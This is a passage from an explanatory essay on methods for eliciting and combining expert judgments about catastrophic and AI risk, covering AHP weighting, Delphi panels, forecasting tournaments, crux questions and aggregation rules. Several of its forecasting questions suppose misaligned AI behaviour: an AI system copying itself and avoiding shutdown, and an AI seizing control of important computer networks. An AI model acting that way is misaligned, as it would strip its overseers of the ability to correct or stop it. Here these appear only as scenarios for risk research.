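Adding a risk's likelihood and severity scores can rank an impossible disaster first. Multiplying them avoids this, but only works if a likelihood score of zero means "impossible". Under a scoring method common in British government, the option that does worst on a criterion gets 0 and the best gets 100. The least likely risk on the list would therefore get a likelihood score of 0 even if it had a 20 percent chance of happening, and multiplying would make its overall score 0 too. Saaty's scale has no zero, so an expert can't say that a risk is impossible, only that it is a ninth as likely as another.

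Multiplying rough scores can also mislead. Suppose a likelihood score of 1 means a 0.1 percent chance and 5 means a 50 percent chance, while a severity score of 2 means 100 deaths and 5 means a million. A disaster with a 0.1 percent chance of killing a million people scores 1 × 5 = 5. An accident with a 50 percent chance of killing 100 scores 5 × 2 = 10. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 for the disaster and 50 for the accident, so the scores rank them in the wrong order. A team that has actual probabilities and death tolls should multiply those, and use AHP only to decide how much different kinds of harm matter.

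### Use by governments

The UK government's manual (2000, amended 2009) acknowledges that people generally find pairwise comparisons easy, but it reports "serious doubts" about AHP's theoretical foundations, calls rank reversal "alarming" and recommends a simpler method of scores and weights. One objection is that experts weight the criteria before anyone has set the scales, so they don't know exactly what they are comparing.

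In May 2024, the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) superseded the manual. The new guidance doesn't mention AHP, but it rules out the usual AHP question about which criterion is more important. Analysts must instead ask how much the difference between the best and worst options on each criterion matters, a method called swing weighting. Safety is very important in a car, for instance, but if all the cars on a family's list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice. If every AI risk on a list would kill about a million people, lives at stake can't help to rank them, so the team should give most of the weight to criteria on which the risks differ.

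Experts can still make pairwise comparisons, provided they compare these differences. A companion guide, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), cautions that pairwise techniques can take longer and make the weights harder to explain. For public spending, officials may use such methods only to narrow a long list of options, and must assess the shortlist by comparing costs with benefits or effectiveness.

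South Korea, by contrast, gives AHP an official role. Since 1999, the government has required preliminary feasibility studies for large public projects such as roads and railways. The guidelines from KDI, a government research institute, include a chapter on using AHP for the final evaluation, which covers choosing evaluators, weighting, scoring and feedback. The criteria include economic feasibility, policy relevance and regional balance.

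The South Korean government sets ranges for the weights. Asia Business Daily's *Pre-Feasibility for Population-Declining Regions to Focus Less on 'Economic Feasibility'* reports a March 2026 plan to change them for 89 areas outside greater Seoul with shrinking populations. Economic feasibility counted for 30 to 45 percent in these areas and regional balance for 30 to 40 percent. The plan would move five percentage points from economic feasibility to regional balance, and the government aimed to have the new system fully in place by June.

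Moving five percentage points of weight from economic feasibility to regional balance can decide a close case. Suppose evaluators compare building a railway with not building it, and building scores 0.3 on economic feasibility and 0.7 on regional balance. The shift adds 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.02 to building's overall score, enough to raise it from 0.49 to 0.51. How a city is classified can also change which criteria apply. According to Asia Business Daily, treating the city of Goyang as outside greater Seoul would add regional balance to the evaluation of its projects, and a 2.083 trillion won railway extension was expected to benefit.

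A Korean study of what influences the results of preliminary feasibility studies, *예비타당성조사결과에 영향을 미치는 요인*, found that the AHP ratings varied with the criterion weights and with the political leaning of the ruling party. This doesn't prove that evaluators favour the party in power, because governments of different parties may propose different projects. But it is a good reason to publish the weights and who chose them. An elected government can defend a weight for regional balance as a policy choice, whether or not the weight measures anything accurately.

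### Checks that a reader can run

If researchers publish their comparison matrices, a reader can test the weights in a spreadsheet. A reader can first remove each item in turn, recalculate, and see whether the others keep their order. In the safety team's example, the pandemic stays first when either the grid attack or the seizure of power is removed, but removing the pandemic changes the order of those two. The team can therefore rely on the pandemic's first place more than on the order of the other two.

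If the items are grouped, the reader can test the effect of the grouping by putting all the items in one list or trying a different grouping. A full test needs new comparisons between items from different groups. A quick substitute is to multiply each group's weight by the number of items in it and rescale the results to sum to 1. In the MIT illustration, this gives the privacy risk and the AI system safety risk the same weight, 4.2 percent, so the whole gap between them came from the grouping.

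The reader can also vary the weights. If the safety team's expert had considered lives 5 times as important as reversibility instead of 3 times, the grid attack would have ranked above the seizure of power. The pandemic would stay first unless the expert considered reversibility about 1.8 times as important as lives, which would reverse the original judgment. In the UK guidance's worked example, raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 percent and lowering two others by five percentage points each changes which option comes first.

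Readers should compare the experts' individual rankings with the group's. Suppose one expert gives three risks weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the group's top priority is a risk that neither expert ranked first.

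## Handling disagreement that survives the rounds

Averaging can misrepresent probabilities as well as weights, so if a Delphi ends in a split, organisers should look for the cause before choosing a formula for combining the answers. A clearer question can resolve some disagreements, but policymakers need to know about others.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the panel on AI-assisted grid attacks finishes its last round with four experts near 2 percent and three near 40 percent. The two groups may disagree about a definition, a fact, a causal model or a value judgement, and the organisers can test for each in turn.

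| Cause | A question that tests for it | Sign that this is the cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Did the forecast attack happen in this borderline story? | Different verdicts on the same story | A rewritten question |
| Fact | What share of substations can operators run by hand today? | Different answers to something that somebody could measure | Research |
| Causal model | If attackers get in and operators can run 90 percent of substations by hand, how likely is a day-long outage? | Different probabilities from the same facts | A separate model for each view |
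| Value | If the chance is 5 percent, should the government spend $1 billion on defences? | Different choices from the same probability | An open political choice |

The facilitator needs to check first that the experts are picturing the same event, because otherwise they will seem to disagree about facts and causes too. A panellist's values should not affect their probability estimates. If they seem to, the panellist may be shading an answer to promote a policy.

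Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for similar causes in public debate. They used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' and identified the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

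Forty percent of the root disagreements on existential risk were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. Facts made up 39 percent of the premises, so the two sides cited many facts but disagreed about relatively few. Computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who took opposite sides, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Nearly half of the root disagreements on jobs were about forecasts.

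Values seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, although the sample was too small to be sure. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman didn't contest her measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good that people were looking for, a disagreement that another study of loneliness wouldn't settle.

These percentages are rough. Guests on one podcast aren't a sample of experts, and most of the paired speakers never questioned each other. The guests also left 42.5 percent of the value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which supports the extraction more than the later sorting of disagreements. Still, the results suggest that sending a panel more background facts may do little to resolve a dispute about existential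 risk. Conditional questions, like the third one in the table, are more likely to show where the experts disagree.

### The policy Delphi

If a panel is divided over what to do, organisers can aim to record the disagreement well. Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 and published it in 1970. *The Policy Delphi* describes a policy issue as one with "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Turoff wanted the panel to produce the strongest possible opposing views on how to resolve the issue. The decision-maker would get the options and the evidence for each, but still have to make the decision.

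The process has six steps. The organisers state the issue and list the options, and the panel takes initial positions. Panellists who disagree give their reasons, the whole panel evaluates those reasons, and everyone then reconsiders the options. In principle this takes five rounds, but most organisers need only three or four because they draft the obvious options themselves.

Panellists rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and for their confidence in it. They can decline to judge, but the scales have no neutral point, because Turoff thought neutral answers added very little to a policy debate. Separate scales can reveal differences that a vote would hide. For example, two panellists might both oppose requiring developers to have a licence to train the largest AI models. If one thinks licences are harmful and the other thinks they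 are a good idea but unenforceable, evidence that they could be enforced might persuade the second but not the first.

In 1970 the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a policy Delphi on civil defence. Panellists chose sides by circling "should" or "should not" within a statement, and wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various sides. The first questionnaire had about 70 items, and the panel wrote roughly eight times as much material in reply. That is a heavy load for everyone involved, so a policy Delphi on AI would probably have to cover only a few decisions.

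Turoff wanted at least four rounds when feelings run high, because panellists with strong views tend to assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will put them right. They don't realise until the third questionnaire that the other side also thinks it has valid points. They then argue more carefully, and a fourth round lets the rest of the panel respond. Some panels start in agreement and end in disagreement because they discover that the issue is harder than it looked. Such a panel would fail a consensus criterion even though it has learned something.

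To find the most divisive items, Turoff recommends an index by Jerry Schneider, who used the method for transport planning in Seattle. The index adds up the differences between every pair of groups' average ratings. Suppose company staff, academics and campaigners give licensing average scores of 3.5, 2 and 1.5 on a four-point scale. The index is 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4. If their averages for incident reporting are 2.4, 2.2 and 2, the index is only 0.8. However, an item would score zero if every group were split evenly between the same high and low ratings, because the group averages would be equal, so organisers should also calculate the index across individuals.

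### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Probabilities should be easier to agree on than policies, since forecasting questions have correct answers even if nobody knows them yet. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce a consensus.

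The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers combined the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team read another's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written explanations. For forecasts about dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities, in percent.

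| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for extinction by 2030 was 200 times as high, so the two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future.

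Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants had sifted the evidence methodically, and suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

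Reciprocal scores are a weak basis for breaking the deadlock because they reward knowledge of other people's opinions. The people who scored best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave extinction by 2100 a median chance of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts.

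A follow-up survey gives a better clue to the cause of the gap. Among people who answered it, the earlier median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 2 percent for AI experts and 0.225 percent for superforecasters, a ninefold difference. When they were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the medians were 6 and 1 percent. When the deadline was also extended to 2200, they were 7 and 3 percent. Much of the relative gap therefore seems to come from disagreement about when AI will become powerful and how quickly disaster would follow. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey question was about human extinction and didn't include the tournament's threshold or specify that AI had to be the cause.

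### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some critics of the tournament thought the participants hadn't engaged enough with one another, or that it had too few experts who could make the case for AI risk well. The institute therefore brought the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

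The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so their medians shouldn't be read as the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, where each person had to summarise the other's position. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The table shows their estimates, in percent, of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

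| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0001 to 2 |
| Concerned | 25 | 20 | 2.4 to 55 |

Even this small change in the estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to take the risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates because of their views, one did so to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

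Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because in a final survey each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. It also isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to fail to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in them said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

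The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which here means questions that will mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on several dozen. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much an answer would change a forecaster's mind and how likely that answer is.

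The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest at 50 percent. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance, with an entropy of 0.500. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if not, it will fall to 15.7 percent. Her expected entropy once she knows the answer is

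0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490

so the question would remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty. That is close to the figures for the highest-ranked 2030 questions in the concerned group. When the researchers looked at each person's own best question, the median was 5 percent for concerned participants and nearly 10 percent for sceptics.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. Concerned participants gave this a median chance of 25 percent by 2030, and sceptics 1 percent. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

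Sceptics could hardly have expected a large change. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate above 1 percent, because the average of her possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1 percent. But if METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments and said demonstrations would shift their views.

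Several popular topics had no value of information for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average more than 4 percent a year and whether the government would require tests before models are released. People in each group also expected to learn from their own side. The most informative 2030 question was whether respected researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would change their minds for concerned participants, and whether superforecasters would for sceptics. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it could also keep the two groups from agreeing.

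The groups agreed more about the long run. Concerned participants saw a 40 percent chance, and sceptics a 30 percent chance, of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. Both groups also gave around a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

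That survey changed the harm and the deadline together, so it can't show how much each mattered. When the organisers kept the deadline of 2100 but asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 32 percent for concerned participants and 1 percent for sceptics. The sceptics' answer was ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, partly because they thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The definition of harm therefore explains some of the gap between the two groups, but far from all of it.

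Koçak and colleagues say the project confirms their finding that disputes about AI risk come from causal beliefs and forecasts, not moral conflict. The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence, which doesn't fit neatly among the five types. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and doubted arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived and gave such arguments more weight. A forecasting question that resolves in 2030 may not settle this disagreement.

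### Conditional trees

Finding informative questions is itself a research problem. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that would substantially shift their estimate and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened.

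These answers form a tree. In an invented example, an expert gives extinction a 5 percent chance overall. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system will seize control of important computer networks by 2030. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 2.5 percent. If it does, the next question is whether governments respond effectively, which she considers as likely as not. Her estimate would be 5 percent if they do and 25 percent if they don't. The three branches add up to her original estimate:

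0.8 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 5 percent

Half of her total risk comes from a branch that she gives only a 10 percent chance. A Delphi panel could spend its time on that branch. Two experts who fill in the same tree can also see where their numbers first differ.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their views. The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Experts tended to value questions about whether people can align AI, while superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm.

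One of the highest-rated questions is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take away many people's basic freedoms in some country, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Governments could watch for such events. The top question was less useful as a warning because it concerns AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response.

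The evidence for the method is thin. All eight forecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly. People may also not change their minds as they predict, though researchers can check this once the questions resolve. The method is also expensive, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing the cost with shorter interviews and help from language models.

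### Eight answers and three averages

After all this work, the organisers may still have two camps and a reader who wants a figure. Suppose eight experts give a catastrophe the following chances, in percent:

0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40

The mean is 12.7 percent and the median 5.5 percent. A third aggregation rule is the geometric mean of odds. The organisers convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20 percent becomes 0.25. They then take the geometric mean of these odds, as when merging AHP comparisons, and get 0.0308. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.0308/1.0308, or 3.0 percent.

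The three rules also react differently when the panel changes. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Rule | The eight answers | A ninth expert says 0.5 | A ninth expert says 20 | The lowest answer is 0.0000001, not 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Median | 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

The mean is the right choice for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct and wants to calculate an expected loss. High estimates have a large effect on it, which makes sense if ignoring a real danger would do great harm. However, differences among the sceptics barely change it. If all four said zero, the mean would only fall to 12.5 percent.

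The median limits the effect of extreme answers, whether they are mistakes or exaggerations, and works well when most answers lie close together. Here no expert answered between 1 and 10 percent, so adding one more expert can move the median from 5.5 percent to either 1 or 10. The result would then depend more on whom the organisers invited than on what the experts know.

The geometric mean of odds counts a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as a doubling of the risk, whereas the arithmetic mean barely changes. It also gives the same result whether the organisers apply new evidence before or after combining the answers. If an incident makes every expert multiply their odds by five, the geometric mean rises to 13.3 percent in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 31 percent if the organisers update first and 42 percent if they combine first.

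Its weakness is that one extremely confident sceptic can dominate it. The last column of the table uses 0.0000001 percent because a sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave that as their initial forecast. Probably no one can tell that probability from 0.1 percent by judgment alone, yet using it instead of 0.1 percent cuts the combined figure to a sixth. An answer of exactly zero would make the combined figure zero.

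All three figures imply a view that nobody on the panel holds, although with a ninth expert the median could match someone's actual answer. The organisers can instead report two clusters, with four experts between 0.1 and 1 percent, four between 10 and 40 percent, and none in between. With so few people, they can print all eight answers and each camp's main reasons.

Clusters can mislead as well. A gap between forecasts may appear by chance in a small panel, so the organisers should check that the forecasters on each side of it also give different reasons. Camps of equal size aren't necessarily equally likely to be right. In the adversarial collaboration, the split was 11 to 11 because the organisers chose it.

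### When a decision needs one number

A policymaker who must either approve or reject a safety rule sometimes needs two clusters of forecasts combined into one number, but often every number in the range would lead to the same decision.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth *p* × $5 trillion, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without it. If it costs $1 billion, it pays for itself whenever *p* is above 0.02 percent. All eight experts put *p* higher than that, so the policymaker can go ahead without knowing which camp is right.

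Now suppose that the only way to halve the risk is a long delay to new AI models, which would cost $250 billion. The break-even probability is then 5 percent, which falls between the two camps' estimates. Four experts' estimates support the delay and four don't. The mean and the median also support it, but the geometric mean of odds doesn't, so a policymaker who asked only for "the panel's estimate" would have left the decision to whoever chose the formula.

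She could ask herself a more useful question, which is how likely each camp is to be right. The average estimate is 0.45 percent among the four sceptics and 25 percent among the other four. If *w* is the weight she gives to the concerned camp, the delay is worthwhile when

0.45 × (1 − *w*) + 25 × *w* > 5

which means when *w* is above about 19 percent. She still ends up with one number, but can now see what it depends on and defend it in public. Past accuracy gives her little help with it. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

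CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability is often the wrong summary, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET connects with "belief", and at most 4/6, which it connects with "plausibility". Policymakers don't need a more precise estimate if both ends of such a range fall on the same side of a decision's break-even point.

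People with very different estimates sometimes agree on priorities. In surveys before and after the 2022 tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion among several risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion in the later survey. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. These answers support more spending on research and preparation, but they are weaker evidence about a costly delay because nobody taking the survey had to give anything up.

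The $10 trillion in the example also depends on a value judgment. Two officials might accept the same 3 percent chance of extinction, but one counts only the people alive today and the other also counts everyone who would never be born. The second could reasonably accept a far more expensive safeguard. More Delphi rounds cannot settle who is right, so the choice belongs with people whom voters can hold to account.

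## Testing whether rounds and weights improve forecasts

Panellists' answers usually move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi, but the range can narrow without the median becoming more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers need questions whose true answers they can find out and a baseline to compare the final answer with. The obvious baseline is the average of the panel's first answers, which requires only one survey. If the final answer is no more accurate than that average, the extra weeks spent on later rounds have increased agreement without improving the forecast.

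### RAND's almanac questions

Dalkey and his colleagues ran tests of this kind in 1968, mainly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people answered about 350 almanac questions, such as how many suicides the United States had reported in 1967. In most experiments they then saw their group's median and middle range and answered again. In the main comparison, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed after feedback, it improved 64 percent of the time, though usually not by much.

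After feedback, the spread of answers shrank more than the error did. Groups that agreed closely before feedback tended to be more accurate, but the same level of agreement after feedback came with a larger error, because some panellists had moved towards the median without learning anything about the question. Anyone who treats a narrow final range as a sign of accuracy will therefore tend to be overconfident.

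The medians improved partly because people who kept their first answers had been more accurate than people who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100, two people say 110 and two say 200, so the mean is 155. If the two who said 200 move to 170 because they see they are far from the others, the mean improves to 140. This works only when the people who keep their answers know more. On AI risk they may just be more stubborn, and the 2022 tournament had people on both sides who wouldn't change their answers.

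The evidence against face-to-face meetings was weaker. In one experiment, ten graduate students answered 20 questions, some by questionnaire and some by discussion. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 and the discussion groups on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were closer on 13 and the other forecasts on 2. This result is more convincing and concerns real forecasts, although only short-range ones about well-documented quantities.

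### Sackman's attack and the replies

Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, thought the method had spread far beyond this evidence. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he examined about 150 studies and judged Delphi by the standards that American psychologists set for tests and questionnaires. He complained that organisers seldom compared forecasts with outcomes, never repeated a study with an independent panel, and chose "experts" by convenience. He also suspected that the feedback manipulated panellists into a "specious consensus". He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. His book *Delphi Critique* followed in 1975.

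Sackman also doubted that experts added much. He asked his students to put future developments in computing and science in order, using the list from Helmer and Gordon's 1964 study, and their rankings correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'. This is weaker evidence against experts than it seems, because the rankings could match even if the students expected everything twenty years later than the experts did, and agreement doesn't show whether either group was right.

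Two replies to Sackman appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor, but argued that this didn't show the method itself was bad. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was meant to help people deliberate about questions that science couldn't yet answer. Coates's defence suits a policy Delphi, but it doesn't help a study that publishes a percentage, because readers will take the percentage as a forecast. Sackman conceded that he had not surveyed all the applications and that his verdict on their results was "suggested, but not proven".

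Organisers can easily meet one of his demands by putting the same questions to two separate panels, as Malcolm Murray's team did with its cybersecurity experts. If the panels disagree, at least one must be wrong, though agreement doesn't show that either is right.

### Counting the studies

Fred Woudenberg reviewed the existing experiments in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991). He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and concluded that panels reached consensus mainly through pressure to conform. Graefe and Armstrong, whose own experiment is described below, read the same review as showing that Delphi had a slight advantage over unstructured meetings. Both readings could be right if the advantage was too small or too inconsistent to count as evidence.

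Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple average of answers from people who never interacted, two in which they did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

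The strength of this evidence depends on which studies are counted. If Delphi made no difference, at least 12 wins in 14 decided studies would happen less than 1 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the first result. The evidence from the comparison with meetings is much weaker. Graefe and Armstrong removed two papers that hadn't measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left three wins, one loss and two ties. Chance alone would produce at least three wins in four decided studies about 31 percent of the time. Counting wins also ignores the size of each improvement and leaves out unpublished experiments.

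The studies also tested rather different procedures. Rowe and Wright (2001) point out in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that most used students and fed back averages without arguments. When researchers added control groups that answered again without feedback, those groups did as well as the Delphi groups or better. Part of Delphi's apparent benefit may therefore come from participants reconsidering their answers.

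Rounds seem to improve forecasts by giving panellists arguments to consider. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, panellists given reasons changed their forecasts less often than those given averages or no feedback, but their changes tended to be towards the truth and their accuracy improved more. Dalkey's team had found no benefit from feeding back reasons, perhaps because students guessing at almanac facts had few good reasons to offer.

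Later rounds can also make answers worse, which is another reason not to keep a panel going until it agrees. In one study, quality rose until the fourth round, and in another, accuracy peaked at the third. In Dalkey's first comparison of Delphi with meetings, the Delphi answers were best in the second round and then got worse.

### Meetings, nominal groups and markets

Graefe and Armstrong (2010; journal version 2011) tested four methods in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and gave every group the same ten questions. In a nominal group, people answer alone, talk, and answer alone again. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose final value depends on the correct answer, and the last price is the group's estimate.

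| Method | Average error, percentage points | Significantly different from meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on two questions |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | Worse on three |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but only Delphi significantly beat the average of its members' first answers. Delphi participants were also the most confident in their group's results, although they reported the most disagreement. People in meetings were the least confident, even though they rated their groups as cooperative.

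The experiment's setup favoured meetings, since the students had no bosses in the room to defer to, and probably put markets at a disadvantage, because traders couldn't explain why they were buying or selling. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, describes a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems in which markets and Delphi performed equally well. So the evidence gives organisers a reason to prefer Delphi to an ordinary meeting, but little reason to prefer it to other methods that collect independent answers and let people exchange information.

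### From almanac facts to catastrophes

Graefe and Armstrong asked, for example, what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, and told participants that the figure for 1900 was 4.1 percent. Forecasting an AI benchmark is somewhat similar, because forecasters know an earlier value, have a rough idea of the trend, and must guess how far it has gone. Dalkey also saw little difference between how his students estimated facts and how panels made short-range predictions.

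Forecasting a long-range catastrophe is much less similar to answering almanac questions. Students' errors about the number of elderly Americans probably vary more than the errors of experts on AI risk, who may all rely on the same untested assumption about how systems far more capable than today's will behave. Almanac questions also have one correct answer, whereas Lorenz and Fritz explain that the chance of a certain kind of attack succeeding is a rate under stated assumptions, and that a single success or failure is compatible with a wide range of rates.

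Whether feedback helps seems to depend on how well the panel knows the subject. Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, who gave almanac questions to staff of a computing company and to naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on the others. A panel that forecasts next year's phishing losses probably knows enough about the subject to benefit from feedback. Nobody knows as much about human extinction as the computing staff knew about computing, so another round on that question could just as easily make the forecasts less accurate.

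### Weighting experts by their record

So far every expert has counted equally. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known version, the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

Alongside the real questions, each expert answers seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each seed question, the expert gives three values that they judge to have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's bins would contain the truth 1, 9, 9 and 1 times on average.

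The calibration score measures how surprising the actual counts are. With *N* questions, *s* for the share of true answers in each bin and *p* for the expected share, the analyst computes

2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks the result up in a standard table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get counts at least this far from the expected ones. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

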